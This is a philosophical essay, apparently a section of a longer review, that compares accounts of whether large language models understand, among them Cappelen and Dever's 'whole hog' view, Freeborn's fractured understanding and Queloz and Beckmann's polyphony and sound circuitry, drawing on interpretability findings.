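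Mariel Goddu, Alva Noë and Evan Thompson replied in *LLMs Don't Know Anything* (2024) that Yildirim and Paul treat a language model as an agent, when it is only a model that agents use. A street map can be accurate, but only the driver reading it knows the way. They hold that knowing belongs to living agents, and they deny that a system could come to understand causes just by learning to predict.

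The point about prediction seems too strong. The random-walk network was trained only to predict, yet it came to represent where most turns lead. It could do this because random walks include many turns that no sensible driver would take, so the data showed where those turns lead too. Whether a system can learn about causes from prediction apparently depends on what it has to predict.

The point about agents is harder to answer, because no discovery about a network's inner workings could refute it. If only living things can know, a language model knows nothing, however accurate its inner map is. But someone who accepts this still has to tell good maps from bad ones. Goddu and her colleagues can call one network accurate and another inaccurate without saying that either knows anything, and a user would still want to find out the same things about the networks.

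### Full understanding, with no new name

By contrast, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue in *Going Whole Hog* that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent, on a par with people, and that ordinary words such as "understands" and "believes" describe it literally.

Their argument starts from an everyday observation. If someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and gives the right answer. They then connect this understanding to other mental states. Anyone who understands a question knows what its words mean, and anyone who reliably answers questions about a topic knows things about it. Knowing something involves believing it. Answering is an action, and actions involve intentions, which involve goals. They conclude that someone who accepts that ChatGPT understands the question should also accept that it has most of the rest of a mind.

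Cappelen and Dever claim only that behaviour is strong evidence of a mind, not that it makes something a mind. Block's lookup machine shows that such evidence can mislead, as all evidence can. A man standing over a corpse with a knife in his hand might be innocent, but that possibility alone is no reason to doubt his guilt. To defeat the argument, a sceptic would have to identify something that the lookup machine lacks, show that minds need it, and show that language models lack it too.

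Cappelen and Dever also defend the reliability of the observation. People almost never mistake a refrigerator for a thinker or a neighbour for a mindless object, and the two put our accuracy at well over 99 per cent. The obvious counterexample is ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that followed simple rules and still impressed some users, but Cappelen and Dever answer that the illusion never lasted. In one transcript, a company vice-president who thought he was typing to a person complained after four of ELIZA's sentences that the conversation was ridiculous.

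Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, reply that a longer-lasting impression need not be more accurate, since a better chatbot might simply produce a stronger illusion. This objection has some force because people built up their good record when only people could hold a conversation, so they never had to distinguish fluent speech from understanding. Cappelen and Dever point out that we readily recognise minds in fictional creatures with very strange bodies, which suggests we do not just look for human beings. But the author decides which fictional creatures have minds, so these cases do not test whether our judgement is accurate.

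A related problem affects tests designed for people. Millière and Buckner (2024) explain in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* that such a test is valid only if certain assumptions hold about how the people who take it think. In one study they describe, GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-olds on stories that test whether someone can recognise another person's false belief. When another researcher made small changes to the stories, its performance fell sharply. Cappelen and Dever would say that poor performance shows how a mind works, not that there is no mind. They imagine aliens with perfect memories who conclude that people are mindless because nobody can recall what happened 742 days ago.

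That may be a good answer to whether ChatGPT has a mind, but it is less helpful for predicting what ChatGPT will do. Cappelen and Dever argue that crediting a chatbot with knowledge makes its behaviour predictable. If Claude knows the capital of Spain, we can expect it to answer other questions about geography. The same inference failed for GPT-4, which could decode ciphers with shifts of 1 and 3 but not 2. They can reply that the inference always allowed for exceptions, but users need to know where the exceptions are, and they can't learn that from the claim that the model understands.

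Cappelen and Dever allow that a model might have beliefs with contents people cannot grasp, or states that resemble belief but are not quite the same. One of their examples is a neuron in GPT-2 that an automatic labelling method associated with truth, skin or sun. They admit that this could just be an odd mixture of familiar contents, which seems likely, since single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Their position is that models understand ordinary questions in the ordinary sense and might also have something stranger.

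### Fractured understanding

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, proposes a deliberately undemanding definition that could apply to a person, a beehive or a neural network. A system understands some property of its subject in so far as it meets four conditions:

1. Part of the system works as an adequate model of some aspect of the subject.
2. This model tracks the property without memorising cases.
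3. Stable links, which Freeborn calls bridge principles, connect the parts of the model to parts of the subject.
4. The system can use the model to work out at least approximately what the property will be.

For a neural network, the bridge principles include the fixed routines that turn information about the world into input and the network's output into a prediction. So the thing that understands is usually the whole working system rather than the network alone.

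Freeborn suggests a test for memorising. Let *ω* be a situation and *π* a change to it that should not matter, such as a new background behind the cat in a photograph. If *p*(*ω*) is the system's prediction, then a system that does more than memorise should satisfy

*p*(*ω*) ≈ *p*(*π*(*ω*))

for every such change across the cases it is supposed to handle. The wider the range of changes it can cope with, and the more compactly it represents the subject, the better it understands.

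In one of Freeborn's experiments, a small network with 4,481 parameters learned to predict a number for each point in a cube. The correct number is zero on the surface of a doughnut-shaped ring. Nobody told the network about rings or holes, but the surface on which it predicts zero also has one hole. Freeborn concludes that the system has some understanding of the shape. However, a separate program extracts the surface and counts its holes. Freeborn describes this program as part of the system in one place and as the investigator's tool in another. If it is only a tool, the system does not seem to meet his fourth condition, because the investigator works out the number of holes.

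Freeborn thinks deep networks often meet the four conditions but fall short of an ideal that scientists and philosophers have long favoured. Under this ideal, an explanation uses symbols that suit the subject, derives the facts from something more fundamental, and covers many facts with a few principles, as Newton's laws do. A network's inner variables often don't match the natural variables of its subject, and its competence may come from many local patterns that do little to support one another. He calls this the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis.

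This proposal mostly implies a difference of degree. Freeborn treats memorising and full understanding as the two ends of one scale, and he thinks much human understanding also falls short of the scientific ideal. A physicist catching a ball relies on a loose collection of rough regularities, which would probably fail on the Moon, rather than solving Newton's equations. The mismatch between a network's variables and those of its subject could be the start of a difference in kind only if the network's own variables were organised in some stable way.

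The definition's main weakness is its breadth. In the 1870s, Lord Kelvin designed a machine that predicted tides with wheels and pulleys, each of which reproduced one regular component of the tide. The machine seems to meet all four conditions: it contained a model, did not memorise past tides, had dials that corresponded to the height of the sea, and produced good predictions. Yet few people would say it understood tides. Freeborn could accept that it understood them a little, since he does not claim to capture the everyday meaning of "understanding". But in that case, the finding that neural networks understand is less significant than it sounds.

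Freeborn's conclusions also do not transfer directly to chatbots. He separates the question of whether language models understand language from the question of whether this gives them an understanding of the world that language describes, and he leaves both for later work.

### Many mechanisms and one answer

The most detailed proposal for language models comes from Queloz and Beckmann, who compare a model to a jury whose members are replaced every day. Each morning, a new panel reads the notes that earlier panels left on a shared table and adds its own. The panels stand for the model's layers, and the table stands for the inner state that all the layers share. Some jurors are experts, while others judge witnesses by their manner or count how often a name comes up. Nobody presides, but the jury has to give a single verdict on the last day.

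One proposal is to call what language models have polyphony, a term borrowed from Mikhail Bakhtin's account of the many independent voices in Dostoevsky's novels. It contrasts with the assumption that a single source of understanding lets a person explain a subject, apply it and notice mistakes. This assumption works fairly well for people, which is why a teacher who hears a good explanation expects good work.

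They find polyphony at several levels. A model may represent one concept, such as Texas, with a family of related features. When Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas, one path goes from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, and another goes directly from Dallas to Austin. In GPT-2, an older model, several components can complete the sentence "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to ..." by copying the name "Mary". If researchers suppress one of these components, others in later layers take over.

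Queloz and Beckmann's strongest evidence that a model may have no single mechanism for a task also comes from GPT-2. In work they describe, Chen and colleagues searched the model twenty times for a small set of connections that could do a task with everything else switched off. They penalised each search for reusing connections found earlier, and still found several sets with little overlap. This shows that several mechanisms can each do the task. It is weaker evidence that the intact model normally uses all of them, since a network may be able to do a task in ways it rarely uses.

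Polyphony makes some natural inferences unsafe. When a reliable circuit for a task is inactive in a new case, another reliable circuit could be producing the answer, so researchers can't conclude that the model is guessing. Success can be just as misleading. Eshuijs and colleagues trained GPT-2 to judge whether film reviews were positive, and it did so accurately. But it relied partly on the names of actors who tended to appear in positive or negative reviews, and changing a name often reversed its judgment.

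### When a model counts as understanding

Queloz and Beckmann base their definition on what they call sound circuitry, a set of features, connections and circuits whose states correspond, and not by luck, to the parts of a subject that matter to a task. The circuitry must also use this correspondence to get answers right. A model understands what it is doing in a given case if its output comes from sound circuitry. For that to happen, the circuitry has to be present in the model, the case has to activate it, the model has to apply it correctly, and it has to control the output. Each condition rules out one of the four possible causes of GPT-4o's bad rhyme.

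A medical example shows what sound circuitry might look like. Jack Lindsey's team gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a headache, nausea and high blood pressure, and had it name one more symptom to ask about. Claude's first choice was visual disturbances, a sign of pre-eclampsia, which is a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The trace showed that the symptoms activated features for pre-eclampsia, which in turn activated features for its other symptoms, so the model was not just linking words that often appear together. When the team suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, Claude's choice changed to loss of appetite, which would suggest a disorder of the bile ducts or gallbladder. The model had represented that diagnosis too, much as a doctor would consider an alternative. This single case supports trust in similar diagnoses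 but not in Claude's medical knowledge generally.

The definition allows sound circuitry to consist of several parts that only work together, as when Claude adds 36 and 59. It doesn't require the model to use the same circuitry every time. It applies only to a stated task and range of cases, so a model can understand how to explain a method without understanding how to carry it out.

Queloz and Beckmann distinguish the depth of a model's understanding from its hold. Depth is how accurate and general the model's sound circuitry is. Hold is how reliably the model activates that circuitry, applies it correctly and lets it determine the output. A model with shallow understanding and a firm hold might have circuitry that handles only 70 per cent of cases but always controls the answer. A model with deep understanding and a weak hold might have circuitry that is right 99 per cent of the time but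 controls the answer in only 70 per cent of cases. If the second model is wrong in all the other cases, both score about 70 per cent.

The first model's errors should be concentrated in the types of case that its circuitry does not cover, while the second's might depend more on the wording of the question, since wording can affect which mechanisms become active. If so, users could get some idea of which problem they face by asking the same question in several ways, even without access to the model's inner workings.

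### Whether statistical terms are enough

Some critics would object to the word "understanding" here and prefer to describe language models as matrix multiplication or pattern-matching. Queloz and Beckmann reply that these descriptions are true but apply equally to good and bad answers. Their example is a doctor deciding whether to trust a model's diagnosis in a puzzling case. Being told that the model matches patterns does not help her, because she needs to know whether it matches the pattern of the disease or only the usual wording of medical texts.

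The doctor might look at the model's record instead. A score of 95 per cent on a medical test is encouraging, but a model can achieve it with shortcuts. A record on similar patients would be better, but which patients count as similar depends on which disease this patient has, and the doctor doesn't know that yet. She therefore has to ask whether the model responds to the causes of the disease, whether it would still be right if irrelevant details changed, and whether its diagnosis fits with its other output about treatment. Philosophers ask the same questions about process when they try to explain what understanding is. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that anyone who tries to avoid the concept of understanding will end up using it under another name.

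Queloz and Beckmann make a good case that users need to know more than a model's record, but a weaker case that users need the concept of understanding. When a computer simulation predicts a storm unlike any on record, weather forecasters trust it more if its equations represent how air and water behave than if someone merely fitted it to past storms. This is the distinction the doctor needs, but few forecasters would say that the simulation understands the weather. Someone who shares Goddu's view can therefore ask all of the doctor's questions and still deny that the model understands anything. Queloz and Beckmann could answer that the disagreement is now only about a word. That seems right, but then their argument cannot settle whether language models have understanding or something else that is useful for similar reasons.

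### Is polyphony a kind or a degree?

Queloz and Beckmann write that the jury's way of working "constitutes a distinct form of understanding". They reject Freeborn's word "fractured" because it suggests the model has lost a unity it should have. A model with several ways to reach an answer can be quicker and harder to disrupt, so polyphony is not necessarily a fault.

Yet Queloz and Beckmann also accept that polyphony is not specific to language models. Different parts of the human brain can perform the same function, which neuroscientists call degeneracy, and this is one reason people sometimes recover abilities after an injury. Years after a physics class, a person may remember only a few disconnected fragments of Kepler's laws. In Queloz and Beckmann's view, people coordinate such fragments better than current models do. A parent who has to explain Kepler's laws to a child will take out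 pen and paper and revise until the fragments fit together.

They call the models' poorer coordination the orchestration gap, and they think it could close. In an experiment they cite, Venhoff and colleagues identified the moves that a reasoning model makes, such as planning, checking and going back. The model it was built from, which had no training in reasoning, could already make these moves but lacked control over them. When the researchers added a simple program that chose the next move and nudged the older model towards it, most of the difference in performance between the two models disappeared.

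If people and models both have many parallel mechanisms and differ only in how well they coordinate them, the difference looks like one of degree. When a learner driver keeps stalling the car, we would call them a beginner, not someone with a different kind of understanding.

A defender of the different-kind view could reply that if the difference in coordination is large enough, so that explaining and applying occur together in people but not in models, then human understanding is a cluster in Boyd's sense and the models' abilities are not. But this only shows that models lack the human kind of understanding. Polyphony is poor evidence that they have a kind of their own, since it mostly explains why a model can have one ability without another.

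Even if a model's explanations came to match its actions, its understanding could still differ in kind from a person's. A person's explanation of a method tends to match what she does because the same plan guides both. Developers might get a similar match in a model by training its explanations and its actions separately until they agreed. They would then match in ordinary cases but could diverge in unusual ones, where a person's would not. An experiment like the proposed one with the 5-8-5 haiku could reveal this.

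The definition also fits the one-concept view better than the phrase "a distinct form" suggests. It mentions features and circuits, but a person could meet the same four conditions if we replaced these with whatever plays their role in the brain. Queloz and Beckmann have arguably described a single standard that people and models can both satisfy through many mechanisms. Their account mainly adds a set of warnings about evidence, which would be just as useful if models turned out to differ from people only in degree.

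### Strange or incomparable

Calling poor coordination a gap assumes that people and models should be judged by the same standard. Oldenburg and colleagues observe that researchers who believe in one universal intelligence tend to treat a system's failures as engineering problems, while pluralists tend to see a basic mismatch between the system and the task. A pluralist might therefore reject the description of models as badly coordinated people and say that their abilities can't be measured on the same scale as ours.

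A well-known attempt at a common measure, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, shows what is in dispute. They score a system *a* by how well it does in every possible environment *e*, and add up the results:

score(*a*) = Σ *w*(*e*) × *V*(*a*, *e*)

Here *V* is the system's success in an environment and *w* is the weight given to that environment. Suppose the only two environments are a medical quiz and a kitchen where the task is to cook a meal. A model scores 0.9 on the quiz and 0.1 in the kitchen, while a person scores 0.6 and 0.9. With equal weights, the person scores higher overall, 0.75 to 0.5. If the quiz gets a weight of 0.8 and the kitchen 0.2, the model scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. Pluralists doubt that any one set of weights is right for every kind of creature.

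Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel defend a similar conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). They call an intelligence strange if it combines abilities in ways that people do not, for example by solving problems no person could solve while making mistakes few people would make. They argue that general intelligence is the ability to achieve many goals in many environments, and that nobody can reduce it to one number without making arbitrary choices. It follows that an absurd mistake does not show that a system is unintelligent, and that a high score on an IQ test does not show that it can do anything else. Testers would therefore be sensible not to assume that one result predicts another.

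But strangeness in this sense is the jaggedness that Nguyen described, which is only weak evidence of a different kind of understanding. Ranking a surgeon against a concert pianist also requires choosing how to weight their skills, even though both have human minds.

The stronger pluralist claim is that models and people face different problems, as pluralists think ants and people do when they find their way home. This would establish a real difference, but it would also leave no shared subject for both to understand, so we could not say that a model understands medicine differently from a doctor. The different-kind view requires enough common ground for that comparison, and there seems to be plenty when a model and a doctor both name a symptom to ask a patient about.

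Millière and Buckner raise another difficulty for those who describe language models as an alien intelligence. The idea is clearly useful in scientific prediction. If AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape by means no biologist can follow, a laboratory can still measure the protein to check the prediction. But language has no agreed standard of success apart from human judgement. When a model interprets a poem or a contract in a way that no human reader would, it is hard to say what would show that it had understood the text differently rather than misunderstood it.

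The objection applies fully to advice, but not to everything that models do with words. A program can check a formal proof, and later tests can confirm a diagnosis, so these checks could show that a strange method works. But no laboratory can measure whether a model was right to tell a patient that an operation was worth the risk, even if a biopsy shows that it was right about the tumour.
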